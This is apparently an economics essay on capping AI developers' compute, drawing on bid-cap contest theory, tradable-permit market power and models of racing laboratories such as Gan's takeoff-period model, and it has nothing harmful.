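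*Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) explains why this differs from Che and Gale's result. In a small, unequal contest, the leader faces a weak rival and the follower faces a strong one, so tightening the cap slightly can suddenly make it worthwhile for the follower to compete in full. In a large contest, everyone faces almost the same set of competitors, so a small change in the cap has only a small effect. The same is roughly true of a small contest in which bidders have private information and look alike beforehand, because nobody is the known favorite.

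Frontier developers fit this only in part. They can't see each other's unreleased models, but everyone knows roughly who has the most chips and customers.

Rising unit costs are more troublesome for a regulator. In one of Olszewski and Siegel's examples, there are enough identical prizes for half of a large field of competitors, and anything beyond the first quarter of a unit is four times as expensive per unit. Without a cap, each competitor in the stronger half buys 5/16 of a unit and the rest buy nothing, so the average is 0.156. With a cap of a quarter of a unit, two thirds of the field buy up to the limit and the average rises to 0.167. The average cost still falls from 0.25 to 0.167, because nobody buys at the higher price. According to the published version, *Bid caps in large contests*, rigid caps always lower total costs in large contests but can raise total bids.

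Each additional chip or unit of electricity plausibly costs more when developers compete for a limited supply. A per-developer limit on chips could then reduce the industry's total spending while increasing the total number of chips used in the race. This qualifies the case for a uniform cap even with many developers, although an aggregate limit on chips would avoid the problem.

A regulator may also have to set a cap years before it knows how unequal the developers will be. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matějka, Onderstal and de Waegenaere, 2002) found that a lower cap can raise total lobbying expenditure once the contestants' values are settled, but always lowers the total expected before they are settled. A treaty meant to last through many changes in which developer leads is closer to the second situation than a rule written for this year's leader is.

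### Bid caps in the laboratory

In *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022) tested Che and Gale's prediction with 240 participants, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn. In each round, two people competed in an all-pay auction for a prize worth 180 points to the stronger player and 60 to the weaker. Participants played 40 rounds with changing opponents and switched roles halfway through. They were paid for four of the rounds and earned 17.58 euros on average.

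Different groups faced different caps. A cap of 200 was not expected to restrain anyone, since neither player was predicted to bid more than 60. The predicted total was 40, with 30 from the stronger player and 10 from the weaker. The predicted total was also 40 under a cap of 53. A cap of 29 is just below half of the weaker player's value, so both players were expected to bid 29, raising the total to 58.

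Weaker players bid more under the strict cap, as the theory predicts. But the differences in total bids were much smaller than predicted, because stronger players competed less aggressively even where the theory didn't predict it. Both types of player also bid zero surprisingly often. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues conclude that caps may raise total spending only if they are mild.

The experiment used students playing for a few euros, who are a poor substitute for companies that plan data centers years ahead. It is still useful evidence that a cap encourages the weaker side. It gives less support to the claim that total spending jumps, which happens only if both sides spend up to the limit.

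### Which contest frontier AI resembles

Even when the winner takes everything, the bigger spender may not be sure to win. A cap can therefore lower total spending in a winner-take-all race, if luck plays a large enough part. Suppose the first developer to make some breakthrough takes everything, but the breakthrough comes at a random time, and doing twice as much research makes a developer twice as likely to make it in any given month. Each developer's chance of being first is then its share of all research, which is the Tullock rule. Klunover and Morgan cite a proof by Baye and Hoppe that some contests of this form are strategically equivalent to innovation tournaments and patent races.

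Economists can describe the range between the two contests by making each developer's chance of winning proportional to its spending raised to a power r. A developer that spends 10 percent more than its only rival wins 52 percent of the time if r is 1, 72 percent if r is 10, and every time in the all-pay auction. Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for frontier AI, so the evidence has to be indirect.

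Large differences in compute seem to decide who can compete. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch argues that companies so far behind probably can't make up the difference by developing better algorithms, copying, or training on the outputs of stronger models. Training on those outputs may make their compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. Epoch acknowledges that its evidence for this conclusion is limited.

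Smaller differences look much less decisive. The best models are not always those trained with the most compute, and Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Leads also tend to be short. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months.

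There is less evidence on how closely revenue follows capability. According to Epoch AI, people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to its smaller and cheaper version, GPT-5-mini, only about 56 percent of the time. Several Chinese models are also among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, although many customers of the American companies don't use it. These facts suggest that a developer can be somewhat behind and still attract users, but they don't show who would profit from a much more powerful system. That expected profit may be what drives the race.

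The lottery therefore seems the better model of today's competition among the leading American developers. These developers are also fairly equal, so there would be little perverse effect even if the auction were the right model. A moderate uniform cap would probably reduce their combined spending, though by less than it reduced the leader's. The case for a cap is weaker if it also covers Chinese developers with far less compute, because the gap is then wide enough that a cap could encourage a discouraged follower to spend more.

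This could change as AI systems take over more AI research. Epoch AI expects that developers with more compute will be able to run more copies of their best systems and speed up their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. A small lead would then grow instead of fading, and the race would become more like an auction. The AI Futures Project thinks the late months matter most for safety, and a cap designed for the present contest could work worst during those months.

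Losing developers can also recover some of their spending by selling or reusing their chips and data centers. *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits* (2020) covers contests in which losers forfeit only part of their outlay, and gives technologies that can be repurposed as an example. If the loser recovers half its spending in the auction with values of 10 and 4, losing costs less, so both sides bid more. The expected total before any recovery rises from 2.8 to about 3.3. Caps between roughly 1.7 and 2.7 now raise the total, and a cap near the top of that range raises it to about 5.3. If frontier AI does become an auction, reusable hardware would make the cap's perverse effect worse.

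### Different limits for leaders and followers

A regulator could set limits by rank, much as Formula One gives its more successful teams less aerodynamic testing. In the all-pay auction, even a small difference in limits greatly changes who wins and how much the developers spend. When both developers have a limit of 1.9, expected total spending is 3.8. If the follower's limit is slightly higher, the follower can always outbid the leader and wins about 95 percent of the time, and the expected total falls to about 2.2. If the leader gets the slightly higher limit instead, the leader wins about 95 percent of the time and the total falls to about 1.6.

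Equal limits produce the most spending of the three because they keep the outcome uncertain. Unequal limits reduce spending by making one developer almost certain to win, so a regulator that set them would come close to choosing the winner. Rank matters much less in the lottery. There, a limit of 1.5 on the leader alone has the same effect as a limit of 1.5 on both developers, since the follower spends only 0.95 anyway.

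Giving the follower a partial advantage can have the opposite effect. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, studied a milder cap combined with a rule that favors one side in a tie. If winning is worth 10 to the leader and 4 to the follower, a cap of about 2.86 and a rule that gives the follower five out of seven ties would make both spend up to the cap. Their total would be about 5.7, twice what they would spend without the cap or the tie rule. An organizer who wants maximum effort would welcome this outcome, but a regulator of frontier AI should want to avoid it most.

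The strictest limit by rank would bar the leader. In an all-pay auction, this can increase spending because the remaining contestants may be more evenly matched. With three developers who value winning at 10, 4 and 3.9, removing the first raises expected total spending from 2.8 to about 3.9. Fang shows that this result does not hold in the lottery. In the same example, the lottery total would fall from 3.3 to about 2.0.

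Such handicaps do less to revive competition when there are two or more strong developers. In their online appendix, Fu and colleagues consider a limit that works like a tax. It can bring much weaker rivals back into the contest when they face a single strong player. With two, each strong player already has to beat an equal, and a weaker rival still has little chance of winning.

Limits based on rank also give developers a reason to look weaker than they are. A company close to the front could delay a release, or keep its best model for internal use, to qualify for the looser limit for followers. A uniform cap avoids this problem because the regulator does not need to know who is ahead.

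## Tradable compute permits with few holders

With tradable permits, the regulator fixes only total compute, so it does not have to choose between a uniform limit and limits by rank. But when there are only three or four frontier developers, every seller knows its permits will help a rival, and a large trader can move the price.

### How a permit system would run

The regulator chooses a unit, such as 10^24 operations of training compute, and a period, such as a year. It decides how many units all developers together may use and issues that many permits, either by auction or for free. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes two common ways of giving permits away. Grandfathering gives each company a fixed fraction of what it used in the past, which for AI would favor the developers that have already built the most. Benchmarking gives each company permits equal to its current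 output multiplied by the amount an efficient company needs per unit of output. Benchmarking works for steel, but frontier research has no obvious unit of output.

Developers then trade during the year. At the end, each surrenders one permit for every unit it used, and any developer without enough permits pays a penalty. RECLAIM, the market for nitrogen oxide permits that opened around Los Angeles in 1994, works this way. *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices* (Kolstad and Wolak, 2003) reports that each credit covers one pound of emissions in a particular year, and that firms have three months after the year ends to match their credits to their emissions. The regulator randomly assigned firms to two overlapping twelve-month cycles so that they would not all rush to buy at the same deadline.

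Carlén (2002), in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Carbon Permit Markets*, points out that firms in carbon markets can emit first and obtain their permits later. A later cut in emissions can make up for an excess ton of carbon, but using less compute next year does not undo a finished training run. A regulator would therefore probably require compute permits before a run starts. This would protect the cap, but it would also give anyone holding spare permits more power over a rival that is ready to begin.

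The penalty has to be large. If an illegal run raises a developer's chance of winning a 120-billion-dollar prize by five percentage points, the run is worth 6 billion dollars to that developer. With a 50 percent chance of detection, only a fine above 12 billion would deter it. The regulator could also cut the offender's permits for the next period, which Carlén mentions as an option for carbon.

### Two proposals for AI

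In February 2026, the World Economic Forum published Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which proposes permits for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would identify these runs by their compute and related signals of capability, cap the total compute available for them in each period, and require developers to hold permits measured in units of compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would make compliance cheaper than evasion. Revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them.

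The most original part of the proposal is a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse, and a safer developer would need fewer permits for the same compute. A run of 100 units would need 80 permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 120 with a multiplier of 1.2. The number of permits required would then reflect how dangerous each developer's compute is, if the evaluators can tell careful developers from careless ones.

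The multiplier also loosens the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, the same number of permits would cover 25 percent more compute. A developer's reward for better safeguards is the number of permits it saves times the permit price, so a large buyer that pushed the price down would weaken every developer's incentive to invest in safety. Christoph describes frontier AI as concentrated in a handful of firms but does not consider whether they could move the permit price. He acknowledges that developers might split their runs to stay below the threshold and that governments might misuse the monitoring system for surveillance.

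Bornstein and Bedi instead aim to reduce electricity use and give academics and small companies a way to earn money from efficiency. They would cap only inference, the computation that answers users' requests, because they fear a cap on development would be harsh and unrealistic. Companies above a certain size would receive free annual allowances, measured in units of power, which they could use, sell or save for later years. The allowances would be free because companies might otherwise move to countries without a cap.

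Each company's allocation is its number of operations multiplied by a benchmark for electricity per operation and by an adjustment factor that is normally 1. This formula does not fix a total, so a company that doubles its operations while the benchmark falls by a fifth would receive 60 percent more allowances.

Their model starts with a company that performs x operations at a cost of a each. More operations improve its results, but by less and less, and the company maximizes

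−1/x^k − ax,

where k describes how quickly the results improve. It chooses x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Once the company can buy or sell the right to perform an operation at price b, it chooses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)),

which is smaller whenever b is above zero. With k = 1 and both a and b equal to 0.01, the company reduces its operations from 10 to about 7.1. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies provably use fewer operations under their system. A company with a large enough allocation is also better off, because it can sell what it doesn't need.

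In the theorem, the company's allocation does not appear in the formula for x, so the whole reduction comes from the price b, which works like a tax on each operation. The model takes this price as given and does not require total purchases to equal total sales. In a real market with generous allowances, the price could fall to zero and nobody would use less. The model also excludes companies that are large enough to move the price or that gain when a rival has less compute.

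A cap on inference might even be counterproductive for a regulator worried about dangerous research. It would free chips for research, the opposite of what Larsen and Dean propose, although it would also reduce the revenue that pays for the chips.

### A dominant developer

*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) was the first formal analysis of how one large firm could exploit a permit market. In its model, the large firm decides how many permits to buy or sell, knowing that its trades affect the price, and many small firms then trade at whatever price clears the market. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009), a survey, also sets out this model.

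Suppose a leading developer and a group of small developers share a cap of 8 units of compute. When the leader uses q units, it values the next one at 10 − q. When the small developers together use q units, they value the next one at 6 − q. The efficient split gives the leader 6 units and the others 2, because both sides then value the next unit at 4. The permit price would be 4 if everyone took the price as given.

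If the leader receives all 8 permits and sells x of them, the small developers pay 6 − x for each. Selling one more brings in the price but also lowers it on all the others, so the extra revenue is only 6 − 2x. The leader gives up a unit worth 10 − (8 − x), or 2 + x. It stops selling when these are equal:

6 − 2x = 2 + x.

The leader therefore sells 1.33 permits instead of 2, and the price is 4.67. The last permit it keeps is worth only 3.33 to it, while the small developers would pay 4.67. Adding up this gap over the 0.67 permits that should have been sold but were not gives a loss of 0.44.

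If the leader receives 4 permits, it buys only 1.33 more, rather than the efficient 2, to keep the price down. The price is 3.33 and the loss is again 0.44. If it receives 6 permits, it has no reason to trade and there is no loss. This illustrates Hahn's result that market power distorts the outcome unless the large firm initially receives exactly what it would use at the efficient outcome. Unlike in a competitive market, the initial allocation affects who uses the compute.

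The regulator would need to know the leader's benefit curve and everyone else's to apply this remedy. But the losses in the example are small. The efficient split creates benefits worth 52, and the dominant seller reduces them by 0.44, which is less than 1 percent. Forbidding trade and leaving all 8 permits with the leader would reduce them by 4, so trade achieves eight ninths of the possible gains even with a dominant seller.

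### When every developer can move the price

Hahn's model needs a large group of small firms to trade with, and frontier AI may not have one. Montero gives an example of how badly the model can perform without such a group. Two identical large polluters should split one permit equally, but one of them starts with all of it. When almost no small firms are present, the model predicts that the two will hardly trade, because even a tiny sale would move the price sharply. Total costs are then twice what they would be if the two firms negotiated. Two AI developers could also negotiate, if each were willing to supply the other.

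Montero also describes a model by Malueg and Yates in which every trader is large enough to affect the price. Each trader submits a schedule of how much it would buy or sell at every price. Buyers understate what permits are worth to them and sellers overstate it, so they trade less than they should. If the leader has all 8 permits and its one strategic rival has the benefit curve 6 − q, the leader sells only 1 permit, and the loss is 1 instead of 0.44.

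In this model, when n traders' benefits fall equally fast, they trade (n − 1)/n of the efficient amount and lose 1/n² of the possible gains. Two developers lose a quarter of the gains, three lose a ninth and five lose 4 percent, so market power alone is a weak argument against permits for five similar developers.

The price in this model stays at 4 no matter how few traders there are, so a regulator watching only the price would see nothing wrong. Montero suspects this is partly due to the restrictions on the schedules. Without them there would probably be several possible outcomes, including the competitive one, and we could not tell from the theory which to expect.

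Under a global cap, countries can be large traders too. Montero notes that a country can influence the permit price even if it distributes its permits among many companies, for example by taxing permit exports or subsidizing alternatives. The United States might well forbid its developers to sell compute permits to Chinese ones, which would split the global market into two, each with fewer traders.

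### Buying permits to weaken a rival

So far we have assumed that the leader cares only about its own compute and the money it makes or spends on permits. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) considers a firm that also competes with the other permit holders for customers. By holding more permits than it otherwise would, such a firm makes permits more expensive and raises its rivals' costs. According to Carlén, this is profitable as long as the price of the final product rises by more than the firm's own average costs. Rivals may eventually have to leave some of their capacity unused.

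In a race, a developer can gain when a rival has less compute, even if product prices stay the same. Suppose two developers use 4 units each in a Tullock contest, where each one's chance of winning equals its share of the compute used. If one buys a one-unit permit from the other and uses it, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. If it leaves the permit unused, its chance still rises to about 57 percent, because the rival has only 3 units left.

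For small trades between equal developers, the share of the buyer's gain that comes from weakening the rival is half with two developers, a third with three and a tenth with ten. Hoarding also becomes less attractive when there are more developers, because the other rivals benefit without paying. If one of three equal developers buys a permit from another and leaves it unused, the third developer's chance of winning rises as much as the buyer's.

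To see how this changes Hahn's result, suppose each permit kept from the small developers is worth an extra 3 to the leader. The losses below do not count this 3 as a benefit, because the leader gains it at others' expense.

| Leader's initial permits | Leader's final holding, no wish to exclude | Loss | Leader's final holding, exclusion worth 3 per permit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
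| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 0.44 | 6.33 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 6.67 | 0.44 | 7.67 | 2.78 |

Giving the leader 6 permits, as Hahn's result implies, now leads to a loss because the leader buys a seventh. A leader that starts with 3 ends up with the efficient 6, because its incentive to save money on permits exactly offsets its incentive to weaken rivals. If excluding rivals were worth more than 6 per permit, the leader would buy too many permits even if it started with none.

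*Market power in emission permit markets* (Hintermann 2015) finds the same pattern for electricity companies, which can pass permit costs on to customers. The free allocation at which a company has no incentive to manipulate the permit price is always below its efficient permit use, and can be negative. A company may therefore gain from a higher permit price even if it has to buy every permit it uses.

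Hoarding permits helps a regulator that mainly wants less frontier computing, because unused permits keep total compute use below the cap. But hoarding also widens the leader's advantage, and the leader can stop at any time.

### Evidence from emissions markets

The best-known case of suspected manipulation comes from RECLAIM. Credits for emissions in 2000 sold for an average of $2.25 a pound in 1999 and $21.11 a pound in 2000. Part of the increase reflected real scarcity, because the surplus of credits over emissions ended in about 1999. But Kolstad and Wolak also found that electricity companies with power plants both inside and outside the Los Angeles district paid 21 to 27 percent more than other participants for 2000 credits, and 25 to 30 percent more for 2001 credits. These companies had paid no more than others for credits for earlier years.

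The most expensive plant in operation usually set one electricity price for all of California, so a power company might overpay for credits on purpose. It could cite the cost of credits to justify a high bid from a plant in Los Angeles, then earn the higher price on all of its plants, including those that needed no credits. It had to overpay for only a few credits. The average trade shrank from 134,000 credits in 1998 to 11,900 in 2001.

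Montero accepts that this kind of manipulation is possible but suggests that electricity companies may instead have bargained badly because they were in a hurry to produce. He also notes that the strategy depended on a thin permit market and on regulators who might ask companies to justify their bids. He concludes that emissions markets in general show no market power of serious concern. In the American sulfur market, four firms received 43 percent of the permits for 1995 to 1999. Studies found that total emissions followed roughly the path expected under competition, and that the large firms mostly bought permits but also made substantial sales.

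Hintermann objects that the sulfur studies did not consider whether firms could pass permit costs on to customers. He examined the ten electricity companies with the highest emissions in the first phase of the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. In at least some months, six of them held more permits than they needed for the entire phase. RWE and Vattenfall held enough to cover emissions even at the 95th percentile of his forecasts, a surplus too large to be explained as a precaution. Hintermann does not claim to have proved manipulation, because outsiders cannot observe how the companies made their decisions.

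Laboratory evidence is also mixed. Carlén reports that earlier experiments seemed to confirm Misiolek and Elder's theory, but that participants had to settle their permit holdings before selling their product. In his own experiment, participants traded both permits and electricity in double auctions, in which buyers and sellers can make offers at any time. One firm had a monopoly over permits, yet prices and permit holdings ended up close to competitive levels. Carlén changed several conditions at once, so it is unclear which one made the difference. His result is still a warning for AI, because requiring developers to hold permits before a training run would recreate a condition of the earlier experiments, in which manipulation appeared.

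RECLAIM began with 390 participants, so none of these markets was as small as a market for frontier compute would be. The water pollution permit market that opened on Wisconsin's Fox River in the early 1980s is closer in size. Montero knows of only one documented trade there, despite large potential savings. Developers that see each other as dangerous rivals might trade just as little.

### Possible remedies

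Auctions avoid the question of who should receive free permits, but they don't remove market power. Montero explains that when every winning bidder pays the same price, a large bidder has an incentive to bid low. It may even do better by skipping the auction. In the example above, a leader that bids honestly gets 6 permits at a price of 4, for a net benefit of 18. If it skips the auction and the small developers take all 8 permits, it can then buy 4 of them at a price of 2, for a net benefit of 24. The developers' combined loss is then 4, nine times the loss when the leader starts with all the permits. *Auctioning Emission Permits with Market Power* (Alvarez and André 2016) likewise finds that, under specific assumptions, an auction always gives the dominant firm fewer permits than the cost-effective amount.

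Montero proposes an auction with rebates. After the rebate, each bidder pays the amount by which its purchases reduce the other bidders' benefits. In the example, the leader's 6 permits reduce the small developers' benefits from 18 to 10, so the leader pays 8 instead of 24. Each bidder then does best by bidding honestly, whatever the others do. Montero applies the method to two wastewater plants and three pulp and paper mills that pollute the Bio-Bio River in Chile. He calculates that they would spend $3.8 million a year on cleanup and $2.5 million on permits, compared with $11.7 million under a uniform standard.

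This auction could suit a small group of AI developers if none of them wanted to exclude the others. But if excluding rivals is worth 3 per permit to the leader, the leader wins 7.5 of the 8 permits by bidding honestly. The auction removes the leader's reason to hold back in bidding, and nothing else was limiting its share.

A holding limit sets the largest share of permits that any developer may own. With few developers, the range of workable limits is narrow. If three developers may each hold at most 25 percent, none of them may own the remaining quarter of the permits. A limit of 40 percent avoids this, but it allows a developer only a fifth more than an equal share, which may prevent useful trades. In the example, the leader should have 75 percent, and a limit that high would not stop it from dominating the market. A developer might also evade a limit by having a friendly company hold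 permits for it.

Permits that expire if unused prevent long-term stockpiling, which can be costly. In Montero's example, a firm that starts with the whole stock of storable permits raises the initial price by 55 percent and total costs by 28 percent. A large buyer raises costs by only 7 percent, because small holders know it will need more permits later and wait for a better price. Safety is also a good reason to let compute permits expire, because storable permits would let a developer save up for one very large training run.

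Even if permits expire, a company can still hoard them within a period. Companies in the European carbon market could not use first-phase permits in the second phase, and the surplus they still held at the end of the first expired unused. A stricter rule could confiscate unused permits during the year and offer them to rivals, but the holder might then start an unnecessary training run just to keep them, which would work against the policy's aim of slowing the race.

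The simplest remedy is to forbid trade and give each developer a fixed share. This prevents hoarding and price manipulation, but it also prevents developers from correcting the regulator's mistakes through trade. If the regulator gives the leader 5 units instead of the efficient 6, the resulting loss is 1. Trade would reduce this loss to 0.11 if the leader had no wish to exclude others, but would increase it if the leader valued exclusion at more than 4 per permit, the efficient permit price.

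With two equal developers, keeping a permit from the rival could plausibly be worth about as much as using it. With three, it is worth about half as much, and with five about a quarter. These rough comparisons from a simple contest suggest that fixed shares are most attractive when two developers dominate. With four or five well-matched developers, a permit market that stops any one of them from buying a commanding share would probably work better than fixed shares.

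## Models of racing laboratories under a common rule

A lobbyist who loses an all-pay auction loses only money, but an AI developer that loses the race may also suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival. Each developer therefore has a reason to want everyone, including itself, to slow down. Researchers have built several models of developers that share such a danger, and most imply that competition makes development more dangerous than the developers would like. The models differ on whether extra developers make matters worse and whether limiting each developer's resources helps.

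### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can improve its chances by skimping on precautions, and only the winner's precautions matter because the other teams stop work once one succeeds. Extra teams can increase the danger, and so can greater enmity between them, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rises when teams know more about each other, which would be a drawback of rules that force developers to disclose their progress. Later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues found that disclosure usually reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

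Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added compute that developers have to buy. Each developer buys as much as it wants at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance, as in the Tullock contest. If there is a disaster, every developer suffers a loss and nobody gets the prize.

The two uses of compute follow these formulas:

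performance: p = B·X_p^β

odds of avoiding a disaster: s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

X_p and X_s are the compute a developer uses for performance and for safety, and A and B are constants that describe its productivity. The exponents β and α describe how quickly performance and safety improve with compute. The exponent θ describes how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance rises.

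Doubling a developer's compute for both uses multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds fall by about 29 percent when θ is 2 and rise by about 19 percent when θ is 0.5. For equal developers, cheaper compute therefore raises the risk of disaster if θ is greater than α/β. If θ is smaller, cheaper compute lowers the risk, so a regulator that made compute more expensive would raise it.

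A limit on each developer's total compute works like a price increase in this model. Both make compute scarcer without favoring either use, so equal developers divide the smaller amount in the same way. Whether a compute cap promotes safety depends on θ, which nobody has measured. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves with compute, but far less than exists for performance. They checked their claims by computing the outcome for many combinations of values, mostly with two developers, but did not prove them.

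The same calculations partly support having one dominant developer. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. Smaller subsidies can make a disaster more likely, even when they go to a developer that is somewhat more productive or more careful than its rival.

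### How delay reduces danger in Gan's model

Gan gives the most detailed quantitative model of racing under a common rule. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute for research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. Research speeds up as the models improve, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning.

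A developer runs some risk in every month that it has a powerful model in use, and a further risk whenever it trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks at every later stage. In Gan's main scenario, a year of this research cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

Hazards add up over time. If the cumulative hazard over the whole period is H, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75 percent.

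A slower developer reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to danger from its existing models. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". This value is about 8.3 percent when developers use half of their compute for research. The extra knowledge removes 10.8 percent of the hazard, and the longer exposure adds back 2.6 percent.

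A month of delay can also have negative value. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule. The case for delay therefore depends on what safety researchers can achieve with the extra time.

### Why racing developers choose a faster pace

In Gan's model, V stands for the value of a month, not the size of the prize as in the Tullock formulas.

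| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main scenario |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| x | Research share | 50 percent when three developers race |
| T(x) | Months until a developer completes the takeoff period | 18 at a 50 percent share |
| H(x) | Cumulative hazard if every developer uses share x | 1.39 at a 50 percent share |
| V(x) | Value of a month | 8.3 percent at a 50 percent share |
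| r | Monthly discount rate, the cost of waiting | 0.25 percent |
| Π | Prize for commercial leadership | 3 times B |
| B | What each developer's business is worth without the prize | – |
| π | The prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
| κ | How strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning | 0.075 per month |

Each developer chooses its research share to maximize

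U = e^(−average H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the probability that no developer causes a catastrophe. It depends on the average of H across all developers, because one developer's catastrophe destroys everyone's business. The second factor discounts later rewards. The third is what the developer can expect to own at the end, given its probability p of winning the prize.

A logit contest determines p:

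p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all developers).

Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a developer one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, instead of 33 percent with no lead. A lead of three months, closer to the gaps that Amodei sees between American developers, raises the chance only to about 38 percent. The odds depend only on differences in arrival dates, unlike in the Tullock contest, where they depend on ratios of spending. Nobody's odds change if every developer arrives a month earlier.

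To find the racing pace, suppose that all developers have the same research share and one of them considers arriving a month earlier.

- Its own systems account for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the saved month adds V/N to the cumulative hazard.
- It receives its reward a month sooner, which is worth r.
- Its chance of winning rises by κ(N − 1)/N². After multiplying this by the prize and dividing by what the developer already expects to own, the gain is κ(N − 1)π/N.

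The developer keeps speeding up until the cost equals the two gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives the racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule sets one research share for all developers to maximize their joint payoff. If they all arrive a month earlier, the whole V counts as a cost. The prize still goes to one of them, so it no longer gives a reason to hurry, and the condition is

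V = r.

Gan calls the right-hand side of each condition a hurdle, the hazard reduction needed to justify one more month of delay. For three racing developers, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent, of which 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary discounting, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to others, and 7.5 from the contest. Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.25 percent. Racing developers therefore refuse many delays that they would all prefer to make together.

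### What the numbers look like

| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three developers, prize awarded by chance | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
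| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan assumed the values in the row for three racing developers (a 50 percent share, an 18-month period and a 75 percent probability) and chose κ so that the model would reproduce them. The other rows are calculated from the model using that κ. The results for four and five developers are identical because the model always reserves 5 percent of compute for safety research, so developers can put at most 95 percent into the race.

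The results are very sensitive to κ. Halving it lowers the racing share of three developers from 50 to 8 percent and the catastrophe probability to 49 percent, a slightly larger effect than removing one of the three developers would have. Doubling it raises the share to the 95 percent ceiling. Small differences in the hurdle also change behavior a lot. The hurdle is 5 percent with two developers and 8.3 percent with three, yet the research share more than quadruples. The direction of these effects is more believable than their size.

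The unlimited common rule is less like a ban on capability research than it looks, because Gan assumes that each developer's total compute doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold over 69 months. By the end, 0.06 percent of it is about 1.7 times the developer's entire starting compute. Chip makers and power companies are unlikely to keep up such growth for nearly six years, and with slower growth the same share would take longer.

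Each distortion does much less damage without the other. If chance alone decided who won the prize, developers would use 0.33 percent of their compute for research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If they still competed for the prize but fully counted the hazard their own research adds, they would use 3.1 percent, and the probability would be 33 percent. Gan calculates that the contest explains 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if he removes it before the other distortion, but 39 percent if he removes it after, for an average of 65 percent. His headline claim that removing the contest closes over ninety percent of the gap therefore holds only if he removes the contest first.

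The second case resembles a liability rule that makes developers pay for the danger they create. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race, also finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment. In Gan's figures, liability alone would remove most of the excess risk, but what remained would still be far above the level under a common rule.

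Gan also describes a way to reach the common pace without a cap. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would move everyone closer to the danger by the same amount, so both distortions would disappear. This is an ideal case and hardly a practical alternative to a cap, because publication takes time, companies keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals.

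### Whether more developers make the race more dangerous

In the racing condition, both parts of the hurdle rise with the number of developers. With four developers, the hurdle is 10.6 percent. A single developer would have a hurdle of r, the same as under a common rule, so adding the second developer causes by far the largest relative change.

Part of this result comes from the assumption, in the main version of Gan's model, that adding a developer does not by itself make the industry more dangerous. With four developers instead of three, each developer's systems account for a quarter of the total hazard instead of a third, so each has less reason to care about its own contribution.

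The alternative is to fix the hazard of each developer's systems, so that a fourth developer adds a fourth source of danger. The racing condition becomes

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB).

The factor 3 is the number of developers in the main scenario and does not change with N. As more developers join, the danger each one takes into account no longer shrinks, but its expected share of the prize does. Winning then matters less compared with B, the value each developer keeps whether it wins or loses. The hurdle is 7.5 percent with two developers, peaks at about 8.3 percent with three, and falls back to 7.5 percent with five.

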